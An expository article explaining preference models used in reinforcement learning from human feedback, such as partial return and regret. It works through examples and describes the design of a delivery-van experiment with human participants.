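# Experiments on how people compare trajectory segments, and which preference model fits their choices

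## Comparing short stretches of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers the reward function from people's choices. People watch two short clips of the agent and say which they prefer, and an algorithm finds a reward function that would explain many such choices. This inference requires an assumption about how people choose, and since 2022 a small group of researchers has been testing such assumptions on people.

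A van is on a grid, four moves from its destination. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the trip ends on arrival. In one clip the van drives two cells toward the destination, and in another it drives two cells away. Both clips earn a total of −2, so anyone who scores them by the reward earned within them must rate them equally. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) open *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a similar pair and suspect that their readers will prefer the clip that moves toward the goal.

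### The van's task in symbols

At any moment the van is in a *state* $s$, here the cell it occupies, and takes an *action* $a$, a move in one of four directions. The move brings it to a next state $s'$ and earns a *reward* $r(s,a,s')$, which is −1 everywhere on this grid. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how the van drives.

A *trajectory segment* $\sigma$ is a short run of consecutive states and actions. Each clip above is a segment with two actions and three states. A segment's *partial return* is the sum of the rewards within it, which is −2 for both clips. The learning algorithm receives the moves and the person's answer, but not the rewards.

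Two more quantities include reward from after the clip ends. The *state value* $V^*(s)$ is the expected total future reward from $s$ if the agent acts optimally from there. It is −4 at the van's starting cell, which is four moves from the destination. The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$, good or bad, and acts optimally afterwards. From the starting cell, a move toward the destination has $Q^* = -1 + (-3) = -4$, which equals the state value, so the van loses nothing by it. A move away has $Q^* = -1 + (-5) = -6$, which is 2 worse, because the van spends one move going wrong and another undoing it. The second clip contains two such moves, so its total loss, called its *regret*, is 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same regrets for its version of the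 pair, 4 for the second clip and 0 for the first.

(Many tasks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$. In the van's task a reward counts the same whenever it comes, so $\gamma = 1$.)

### From two scores to a probability

People are not perfectly consistent, so a preference model predicts a probability and not an answer. It starts from a score $f(\sigma)$ for each segment, computed from the reward function. Partial return is one candidate for the score and negated regret is another. The usual formula then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

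$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$, and the right side is the logistic function of the gap. The probability is 0.5 when there is no gap and 0.98 when the gap is 4. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and it was around long before this use. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points is used to estimate how often one beats the other.

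To account for how decisive people are, the model divides both scores by a *temperature* before applying the formula. As the temperature nears 0, the higher-scoring clip is chosen every time, and at a high temperature the choice approaches a coin flip. Some papers instead multiply the scores by the inverse of the temperature, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) does. Others leave the temperature out, since multiplying every reward by a positive constant has the same effect on the probabilities and does not change which policy is best. When the rewards are fixed, however, a model could fit human choices poorly just because its scores are too large or too small, so Knox and colleagues fit a scaling factor for each model before comparing them on those choices.

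Under the formula, the chance of an absurd answer approaches zero as the gap grows, but real people misclick however obvious the question. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

### Fitting a reward function to choices

Learning runs the formula in reverse. The algorithm tries out candidate reward functions, computes how probable each one makes the choices people actually made, and keeps the candidate that makes them most probable. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

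$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the candidate, and $\mu$ records the answer as $(1,0)$ if the person chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ if they chose the second, and $(0.5,0.5)$ if they had no preference. If the person chose a segment, only one term is nonzero, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. Papers usually report the average loss, which is the sum divided by the number of choices.

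| Gap between scores | Probability of choosing the higher-scoring clip | Loss if the person chooses it | Loss if the person chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Suppose somebody picks the clip in which the van heads for its destination, and we test the true reward of −1 per move as a candidate. With the same choice and reward function, partial return scores the clips equally, so the loss is 0.693, whereas negated regret scores the chosen clip 4 higher, so the loss is 0.018.

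An algorithm that assumes partial return will therefore favour a different reward function. A candidate that gives 0 for each move toward the destination and −2 for each move away fits much better, because the partial returns become 0 and −4 and the loss falls to 0.018. (Fitting a single choice would widen the gap between the returns without limit. Settling the scale takes many choices, some of them going the other way.) The regret model, by contrast, leads to a reward of −1 for every move from the same data.

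### How much harm the wrong model does

Assuming partial return when people choose by regret does less harm than one might fear, at least on average. The numbers 0 and −2 are the action values minus the state value, which is called the *optimal advantage*. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that when people choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. If the approximation were exact, the best policy under the learned reward would also be the best under the true one. That policy would also be easier to learn, because the reward for each move would show whether the move was right.

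Adding a constant of 1.5 to every reward in the mistaken function makes a move toward the destination earn 1.5 and a move away earn −0.5. Both clips go up by 3, so the gap between them stays at 4 and the predicted choices do not change. The choices therefore can't be used to determine which constant is right. But a van that shuttles back and forth now earns 1 on every round trip, indefinitely, so an agent that maximises its total reward will never deliver anything.

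Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small gridworlds, with artificial choices generated by regret. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the best closed loop in the grid had a positive or negative total. They concluded that the mistake is not ruinous on average, but that it often biases the agent arbitrarily toward ending the task or avoiding its end. This bias seems the more worrying finding for anyone who trains a single agent rather than averaging over many.

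### Partial return as the default

The partial return assumption became widely used because of 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, which scaled learning from comparisons up to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, taking an average of three to five seconds per pair, and most of the tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback. The algorithm scored each clip by its summed reward. The clips generally began from different states, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", but the learning still worked.

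*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, latest version April 2026) says that most work in the field still assumes people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the reward within it. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) describes the field the same way but drops the assumption for its own algorithm, because a person would favour an agent moving closer to its goal over one moving away even if their average distance from it were equal. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) objects that most existing methods assume a choice reflects only the reward in the observed stretch, when people also imagine how the behaviour will continue.

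*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by simulating choices between whole trajectories. According to its appendix, labelling segments by partial return would produce answers that do not match human judgments.

The practical success of the default model, partial return, is weak evidence that people choose between segments that way. If Knox and colleagues are right, an algorithm that assumes partial return would often train a decent agent even if nobody used it to choose.

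### What a test needs

Collecting many choices and comparing the models' losses can't determine which model fits better if the reward function is unknown. On the van's grid, the regret model with a reward of −1 per move and the partial return model with the optimal advantage as its reward give the same choice probabilities for every possible pair of clips, so no amount of data could separate them. Someone has to specify the reward function independently of the choices.

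Knox and colleagues invented a delivery game, fixed its costs and payoffs, and explained them to participants as amounts of money. They did not give this *taught reward* to the algorithm that learned a reward function from participants' choices. They used it to compute each preference model's score for each clip and so to check the model's predictions. They also used it to evaluate the learned reward function, by taking the best policy under that function and measuring how much taught reward the policy earned.

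The 2017 experiments also had a grading step of this kind, since Atari games and simulated robots have built-in rewards. But the contractors were given only a one- or two-sentence description, so it is unknown whether they had the built-in reward in mind when they chose. Teaching participants the reward reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because a participant who forgets the penalty for a brick road may look, in the data, like someone who follows a different preference model.

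### How people choose, and how one would want them to

Which model predicts people's choices is a descriptive question. Knox and colleagues distinguish it from the normative question of which way of choosing would give a learning algorithm the most information about the reward, if researchers could pick how people choose.

A gamble shows why the two need separate answers. The agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins some positive amount half the time and loses 10 the other half. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. People who choose strictly by partial return, without any noise, would rank the winning clip above the safe clip and the safe clip above the losing clip, whether the prize is 9 or 11. An algorithm could not learn whether to gamble from any number of their choices. It could learn this from people who judge the decision and ignore the luck,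 because they would favour both risky clips over the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe clip over both when it is 9. Noise in the first group's choices would help if they chose the winning clip more reliably when the prize was bigger, because the algorithm could then learn from how often they chose it as well as from the ranking.

More generally, a preference model is *identifiable* if unlimited choices generated by it, covering every pair of segments, would determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. They also prove that the partial return model can fail to be, even when choices are noisy, in tasks whose length depends on what the agent does, such as the van's. People who chose by partial return would give the same answers whether the reward for each move was 1 or −1, but if it was 1, the van should never arrive.

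None of this shows how people actually choose, and identifiability is only one possible standard. Dandekar and colleagues study how people's beliefs about the agent's competence affect their choices, and which beliefs lead to the most useful ones. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. Someone who imagines a flawless driver will prefer the cliff road, and may be right that it is the best route for such a driver. But if training produces a car that drives a little worse, it would have been more useful to prefer the long road.

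Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take a third approach, which they call prescriptive. They keep the reward fixed, pick a preference model, and then try to bring people's choices closer to that model through training, extra information on the screen or a differently worded question.

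## The rival models and where they disagree

The preference models in this section share the logistic formula and differ only in how they score a clip. The score can depend on three quantities: the value of the clip's first state, the reward earned during the clip, and the value of its last state. A clip of $n$ moves starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_n$, and earns rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}$, one for each move.

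### Four ways to score a clip

Partial return counts only the reward earned during the clip:

$$f_{\text{partial}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

The *expected-return model* adds the value of the final state, so it also counts what the agent could still earn after the clip stops:

$$f_{\text{expected}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)$$

Knox and colleagues tried this model in 2022 because they found it plausible that people ignore how good the starting position was. In their appendix, the score has a minus sign in front, which would make people prefer the clip with the worse prospects. This looks like a mistake carried over from the formula for regret, where a higher value counts against a clip. Deleting the start-state value from that formula leaves exactly the expression they printed. They also report that the regret model "outperforms or matches" this one at learning rewards,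 and a model with reversed preferences could hardly have matched it.

*Change in expected return* subtracts the value of the starting state:

$$f_{\Delta}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

A score of 0 means that what the agent earned during the clip, plus the most it can expect to earn afterward, equals the most it could expect to earn at the start. If chance plays no part, the score can't be positive, because $V^*(s_0)$ is the most the agent could earn from the clip's first state.

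Regret, in symbols, is the sum of each action's shortfall against optimal play:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \Big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The score is the negative of this sum, so a clip without mistakes gets the highest possible score, 0.

In a deterministic task, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is just the reward for the move plus the value of the state it leads to. The shortfalls in a two-move clip then add up to

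$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big] = V^*(s_0) - (r_0 + r_1) - V^*(s_2)$$

The value of the middle state cancels, as do all the intermediate values in a longer clip, leaving the change in expected return with its sign flipped. In deterministic tasks, therefore, negated regret and change in expected return are the same model.

Knox and colleagues introduced the right-hand side in 2022 as the deterministic form of regret, and their participants judged only a deterministic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later named the expression and proposed treating it as a separate model, because it differs from regret when the task involves chance.

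### One formula with adjustable weights

Instead of deciding in advance which quantities matter, one can give each its own weight and estimate the weights from people's choices. Knox and colleagues call this the *logistic-linear model*:

$$f_{\text{linear}}(\sigma) = w_{\text{start}} V^*(s_0) + w_{\text{partial}} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + w_{\text{end}} V^*(s_n)$$

Particular weights turn it into each of the other models.

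| Model | Start-state value | Partial return | End-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in expected return | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, deterministic tasks | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret, tasks with chance | no weights give it in general | | |

Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number only changes the temperature. The last row has no weights because, when chance affects outcomes, regret depends on what each action was worth before its result was known, and none of the three quantities includes that.

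The logistic-linear model contains the others as special cases, except for regret when outcomes involve chance, so it will fit the choices used to estimate it at least as well as they do. The fitted weights are more interesting because they may fall between those of the named models. For example, a person might allow for a clip's good starting position, but only by half.

Researchers can also change how a score turns into a choice. If people answer at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the choice probability $P$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon/2$, whichever score was used to compute $P$. Christiano and colleagues fixed $\varepsilon$ at 10%, while Knox and colleagues estimated it from the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a noiseless version of each model, which always picks the clip with the better score, to check whether a result depends on the logistic curve.

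### Good driving against a good position

Suppose that the delivery van gets a reward of $-1$ for every move except the final move onto the destination, which gives $50$. If the van is $d$ moves from the destination and drives optimally, it gets $-1$ for each of the first $d-1$ moves and then $50$, so its state has a value of $51-d$.

In segment D, the van starts 10 moves from its destination and drives straight toward it, stopping 7 moves away. In segment E, it starts 4 moves away, drives to 3, backs up to 4, and returns to 3.

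| | Segment D | Segment E | Probability of choosing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-state value | 41 | 47 | |
| End-state value | 44 | 48 | |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | 0.50 |
| Expected return | 41 | 45 | 0.02 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The clips tie under partial return because each contains three moves. All the regret in segment E comes from backing up. That move took the van from a state worth 48 to one worth 47 and carried a penalty of 1, leaving a total of 46, a loss of 2.

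Regret and expected return disagree strongly here. Segment E begins with a head start worth 6. Expected return includes this head start, while change in expected return subtracts it. Someone waiting for the parcel might reasonably prefer E because that van is nearly there, while a driving instructor would prefer D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' standard question, "Which path do you prefer?", can be read either way.

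The logistic-linear model can give partial return and end-state value a weight of 1 each and subtract the start-state value, or head start, with weight $w$. Segment D's score then exceeds E's by $6w - 4$, which is positive only if $w$ is above two thirds. A person with $w = 0.5$, exactly halfway between expected return ($w = 0$) and regret ($w = 1$), would still lean toward E, choosing D with probability 0.27. On this pair, their choices would look like those of someone who follows expected return.

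(A person who looked only at how much nearer the van got to its destination, a rule called *progress*, would also choose D. This pair can't separate that rule from regret.)

### A good decision with a bad result

An experiment can separate regret from change in expected return only if the task involves chance. In the version of the previous section's gamble with the larger prize, the safe action gives a reward of 0, the gamble gives 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the episode ends either way. Gambling has an expected return of 0.5, so it is the right decision, and the starting state's value is also 0.5.

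In one clip the agent gambles and loses, and in another it plays safe. Nothing happens after either clip, so both end-state values are 0.

| Score | Lost gamble | Safe action | Won gamble | Probability of choosing the lost gamble over the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −10 | 0 | 11 | 0.00005 |
| Expected return | −10 | 0 | 11 | 0.00005 |
| Change in expected return | −10.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 0.00005 |
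| Negated regret | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.62 |

Only the regret model predicts a preference for the lost gamble. Gambling was the best decision available, so it has zero regret, whereas playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The predicted preference is mild because this difference is small.

The regret model also implies that people are indifferent between a clip in which the agent wins 11 and one in which it loses 10, since the agent made the same decision in both. Half of them should then choose the clip in which it loses. This is hard to believe of people who have been told that the numbers are money and simply asked which clip they prefer, but easier to believe if they are asked which agent decided better.

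The table also shows why Knox and colleagues needed a general formula for regret. The deterministic formula is change in expected return with its sign flipped, so it would give the lost gamble a regret of 10.5, the safe action 0.5, and the won gamble −10.5. An optimal action would then look far worse than a mistake whenever it was unlucky. They wanted optimal behaviour always to have a regret of 0 and anything else to have more, a property on which their proof of identifiability relies. So they measured the luck in each move,

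$$\text{luck}_t = \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

and added it to the deterministic regret. The luck is −10.5 for the lost gamble and 10.5 for the won one, and adding it brings both regrets to 0.

Knox and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the deterministic formula can represent a preference over outcomes, and the general formula a preference over decisions. The two formulas always give the same number in a deterministic task, so people's choices there can't show whether they are judging outcomes or decisions.

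Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference by adding tunnels to the delivery grid. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, and if a sheep is standing on that exit, the van loses 50 and the trip ends. They compare a path that has the better outcome with one that has the better decisions. By their definitions, change in expected return favours the first path and regret favours the second. The picture's caption lists change in expected return as favouring both, which must be a slip, because they introduce the picture as a case where the two measures differ.

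### Which pairs can tell the models apart

If two clips start in the same state or end in the same state, that state's value appears in both scores and cancels. The value of the end state also drops out if both clips finish the episode, since no more reward can be earned. In deterministic tasks, the models a pair can test therefore depend on how the clips' start and end states are related.

| The two clips have | Models that must agree |
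|---|---|
| the same start, and both end the episode | all four |
| the same start but different ends | regret, change in expected return and expected return |
| different starts, and the same end or both end the episode | partial return with expected return; regret with change in expected return |
| different starts and different ends | regret with change in expected return |

The van pair that opens the previous section belongs in the second row, because both clips start in the same cell. Their expected returns are −4 and −8, a gap of 4, the same as for regret. Choosing the first clip is therefore evidence against partial return, but it doesn't favor regret over expected return. Distinguishing those two models requires a pair with different starts, such as D and E.

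Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both clips in a pair start from the same state, so in their deterministic experiments any evidence for the regret model equally supports the expected-return model. Their task with tunnels can separate regret from expected return and change in expected return, but not those two from each other, because the shared start-state value cancels whether or not luck is involved. Knox and colleagues used some pairs with different starts in 2022, so their data can provide some evidence on whether people take the starting position into account.

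Even when two models differ on a pair, they may favour the same clip and differ only in how confidently they do so. A single choice then tells the experimenter little. In deterministic tasks, Knox and colleagues split the gap in regret into two parts:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \big(\text{gap in partial return}\big) + \big(\text{gap in change of state value}\big)$$

Both differences on the right-hand side are $\sigma_1$ minus $\sigma_2$, and a clip's change in state value is its end-state value minus its start-state value. Regret and partial return favour opposite clips only if the second difference has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude.

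They illustrate this with clips of two cars. One car speeds toward a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while the other was about to crash but only scraped the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second car has touched the wall. But the second car has gone from a near-certain crash to safety, while the first has done the reverse, so regret favours the second clip. A test built mostly from such conflicts will distinguish between the models much better than one built from random pairs, but its average loss does not measure how well either model would do on the clips a learning algorithm normally shows people.

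An experiment can separate regret from change in expected return only if it includes pairs in which the better decision had the worse luck, such as a wise gamble that lost and an unwise one that won. The 2022 study had no such pairs because its task was deterministic. Its participants' choices therefore cannot show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes, however well regret fits them.

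### What regret assumes about people

To choose by regret, people have to be able to tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. A beginner comparing two stretches of a chess game, for example, may not know that a quiet move lost the game. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with less expertise will be less able to make this distinction. They compare the assumption that people can make it to one common in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying demonstrations. Researchers in that field often assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, perhaps with some noise.

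Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people may approximate regret by fast intuition rather than calculation. On an open road, anyone can see that backing up was a mistake without knowing that its regret is 2. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues made bad behaviour easy to spot but the best route hard to work out from most cells, so that people would sometimes break the assumption. A good fit in this game is more persuasive than one in a game where the best route is obvious.

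Expected return and change in expected return also depend on knowledge, because both use $V^*$. A person who misjudges how much a position is worth will depart from all three models that use $V^*$. Only partial return avoids this problem, because it ignores what happens after the segment.

Only the regret model assumes that people judge the decision and ignore luck. It predicts that if a lottery ticket is a bad bet, people will prefer a clip in which nobody buys one to a clip in which someone buys one and wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the quality of the decision or the desirability of the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. They also remark that the deterministic formula seems to suit people who judge by outcomes in a task with chance, since it includes the start and end states without correcting for luck. If they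 are right, the same person's choices might fit regret in one experiment and change in expected return in another.

The value terms contain a further assumption, about how much people care about later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$, change in expected return becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

and regret multiplies the shortfall on move $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The values themselves must use the same factor. Nobody can observe the factor a person uses, and Knox and colleagues point out that, according to research in psychology and economics, people typically don't discount at a constant rate anyway. Their default of $\gamma = 1$ seems reasonable for a short delivery, where a participant can see the whole map, and less so for a task that takes months.

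Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including theirs.

### When the person is wrong about the task

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object to relying on correct beliefs at all, since one reason for building AI systems is to help where people can't make good decisions themselves. Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*:

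$$f_{\text{boot}}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

The formula is the expected-return model with $V^*$ replaced by $V$, the return the person believes the agent will go on to get. That belief may be wrong. If it matches optimal play, $V$ equals $V^*$ and the two models are the same. If $V$ is 0 in every state, the score is just partial return.

In one example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left edge of the grid, and the other shows two steps right, toward the treasure. Partial return favours the left step because its total penalty is smaller. Somebody who sees the left edge as a dead end would choose the two steps, but somebody who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose the left step as the quicker route.

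Now suppose that the grid does not wrap around but the person thinks it does. A learning algorithm that assumes regret and correct beliefs fits the person's preference for the left edge by assigning a large reward there, which sends the robot to the wrong side of the grid. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can instead assign a high $V$ to the left edge and learn a reward function that still favors reaching the treasure. The robot is then trained on the reward function alone, without $V$.

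Choices alone can separate the reward from $V$ because the reward counts at every step of a clip, while $V$ counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on the reward. Marklund and Van Roy credit this observation to Knox and colleagues.

They also prove that the separation works under two conditions. First, the person's preferences between whole futures must be consistent with some reward function. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following the first to those they imagine following the second, and they must believe that any clip's effect eventually fades. Then at least one pair of reward function and $V$ reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and the reward function in every such pair ranks whole futures as the person does. This holds even if the person imagines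 the future inaccurately.

To test this, they simulated two people with the same goal on a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. When no pair of clips ended in the same state, it took roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 cells. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state.

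The method's protection against false beliefs depends on how people choose. If they choose by regret and wrongly think the grid wraps around, an algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can reproduce their choices by setting $V$ to 0 and treating the mistaken advantages as rewards. The robot then heads for the left edge again. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that when people choose by regret, none of the three learning models they compare (partial return, regret and bootstrapped return) reliably recovers a person's goals unless that person's beliefs are correct.

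Later work has adopted the formula without testing it on people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses $V^*$ as the value function, which turns the formula back into the expected-return model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the formula closely related to change in expected return and leave it to future work.

Testing bootstrapped return on people would be harder than testing the other models, because teaching participants the reward does not fix what they believe about the future. Since $V$ can vary from state to state, bootstrapped return can accommodate many of the choice patterns that would count against expected return, though not comfortably all of them. Segments D and E both cost 3, so under bootstrapped return a person leans toward D only if they expect a higher future return for a van 7 moves from its destination than for one 3 moves away. Hardly anyone who understood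 the game would expect that. If people do favour D, the natural remedy is to add a term for the starting state, which Marklund and Van Roy mention as an easy extension.

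## How the delivery-van experiment was designed

Knox and colleagues recruited participants for their delivery game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online jobs. They posted the study in 2022 and published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Their code, data and participant interface are public, so anyone can copy the map and rerun the sessions.

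### The map and its prices

The van drives on a 10-by-10 grid, moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time, and the same move from the same cell always has the same result.

| What the van does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | +50, and the trip ends |
| Hits a sheep | −50, and the trip ends |
| Moves onto white road | −1 |
| Moves onto brick | −2 |
| Moves onto a cell with a coin | +1 on top of the road's cost |
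| Moves onto a cell with a roadblock | −1 on top of the road's cost |
| Drives into a house or the edge of the map | stays put and pays the road cost of its current cell |

Coins never disappear, but a coin at best cancels the cost of the road under it. A van can't collect one repeatedly by bumping into a house either, because a bump doesn't earn the coin. Knox and colleagues chose a map on which the best plan from every cell is to reach the destination, so it is never best to hit a sheep or drive around forever.

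In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, slides for a talk about the work, Knox lists six numbers as the whole reward function: −1, −2, +1, −1, −50 and +50. An algorithm that learns from the choices has to work out these six numbers, or others that lead to equally good driving.

In this game, it is easy to spot bad driving but hard to find the best route. Suppose the destination is straight ahead, behind a strip of brick, and a clear white road runs alongside. Going around adds two moves. If the strip is one cell deep, crossing it is better by 1. If it is three cells deep, going around is better by 1. At two cells the routes are equal, unless a single coin on the side road makes going around better. A participant would have to make many such comparisons at once to find the best route across the map. Knox and colleagues wanted this difficulty because they thought it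 was typical of many common tasks.

### A session from start to finish

Participants had to be in the United States and have completed at least 100 jobs on the site, with an approval rating of at least 99%. Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people and kept the data from 50, after excluding those who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep.

Each participant received $5, which was meant to equal $15 an hour based on the median time in a pilot study. That implies a session of about 20 minutes. The reported total cost was $2,145, which is $15 for each of the 143 people, so one of these figures may be wrong. Because of a mistake, participants never saw the consent form that the university's ethics board had approved. Knox and colleagues reported this to the board, which allowed them to use the data.

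The session began with instructions that gave every reward as a sum in US dollars and described the goal as getting the best financial outcome for the vehicle. This avoided the technical terms "reward" and "return". Between instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two ideas. They finished the training with two trips on the map used in the experiment. Knox and colleagues wanted people to learn the rules and prices and to get a sense of how good or bad different kinds of driving were.

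Participants then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips in random order. The screen showed two short paths side by side, with four buttons labeled "left", "right", "same" and "can't tell".

A "same" answer counts as half a vote for each clip. A model's loss on it is lowest, at 0.693, when the model predicts a 50% chance for each clip, so even a perfect model's average loss would depend on how often people answered "same". Knox and colleagues dropped the "can't tell" answers. Fifty people judging 40 to 50 pairs each would give between 2,000 and 2,500 answers, but the final dataset has 1,812. If the dropped answers account for the whole difference, they made up between 9% and 28% of the total. People presumably gave them on the harder pairs, so dropping them probably makes people look more predictable than they were.

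The comprehension test came last. Four of its seven questions asked what happens when the van meets a house, a sheep, a roadblock or brick. Two asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick is ever a good choice, and the right answer to both is yes. The remaining question asked for the goal of the game. Participants got a full point for "to maximize profit", but only half a point if they also ticked "to get to a specific location". Knox and colleagues set the pass mark at 4.5 out of 7 after looking at the distribution of scores, to balance good comprehension against keeping enough data.

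### Choosing which clips to compare

Randomly chosen pairs would have contained many on which regret and partial return favour the same clip. Knox and colleagues instead selected pairs as follows:

1. They listed every possible segment of three moves and paired the segments exhaustively, which gave nearly 30 million pairs.
2. For each pair, they calculated the gap in partial return and the gap in change of state value. These two numbers place the pair at a point on a chart, and their sum is the regret model's gap between the clips.
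3. They kept the pairs at a chosen set of points, spread widely over part of the chart, with many where regret and partial return favour opposite clips.
4. At each point, they sorted the pairs into four groups, according to whether the clips finished the trip and whether they shared a start or an end. They discarded pairs that fitted none of the groups.
5. They drew 20 pairs at random from each group at each point, or took them all if there were fewer than 20.
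6. They showed each participant 50 pairs drawn at random from the resulting pool, and kept collecting until they had roughly 20 judged pairs per group.

The figure of 30 million seems to include each pair twice, once for each left-right order. The map has at most 100 starting cells, each with 64 possible three-move sequences, so there are at most 6,400 segments and about 20 million different pairs.

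Partial return and regret can favor different clips. Suppose that the destination is straight ahead, beyond a roadblock. In the first clip, the van drives three cells forward, over the roadblock. Going around would have given a lower return, so the clip has no regret. Its partial return is −4, and the van's state value rises by 4. In the second clip, a van on a clear road backs up, drives forward and backs up again. The partial return is higher, at −3, but the van's state value falls by 1 and the regret is 4.

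The first clip's partial return is therefore 1 lower, but its change in state value is 5 higher, so it is 4 better in regret. With unscaled scores, the partial return model predicts that 27% of people will choose the first clip, and the regret model predicts 98%.

The four groups differ in which models they can test.

| The two clips | What a choice can test |
|---|---|
| stop before the trip ends; same start, different ends | partial return against the models that count the end state |
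| stop before the trip ends; different starts and ends | partial return, expected return and regret against one another |
| finish the trip; same start and same end | nothing, because all the models predict the same choice |
| finish the trip; different starts, same end | regret against partial return and expected return |

Pairs that finish the trip from the same start can still help to measure how consistently people choose the better clip.

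Taken literally, the sorting rule also means that no pair chosen this way included both a van that hit a sheep and one that didn't. The rule discarded pairs in which only one van finished the trip, and if both finished, they had to finish in the same place.

Knox and colleagues drew equally from each group, so they sampled unusual combinations as often as common ones where enough pairs existed. The 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, an average of fewer than 1.5 answers per pair. This covers the chart well but gives little evidence of how far people agree on any particular pair.

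### More pairs, to help partial return

Knox and colleagues originally planned to learn reward functions from these choices alone. But the algorithm that assumed partial return did worse than random driving, so they ran a second stage of data collection solely to improve its performance. This stage added two kinds of pairs.

One kind of comparison paired a clip that finished the trip with one that didn't. Knox and colleagues made these pairs by randomly matching clips from the existing pool, using each clip at most once. They hoped the pairs would help the algorithm distinguish the large rewards at the end of a trip from the small ones along the way.

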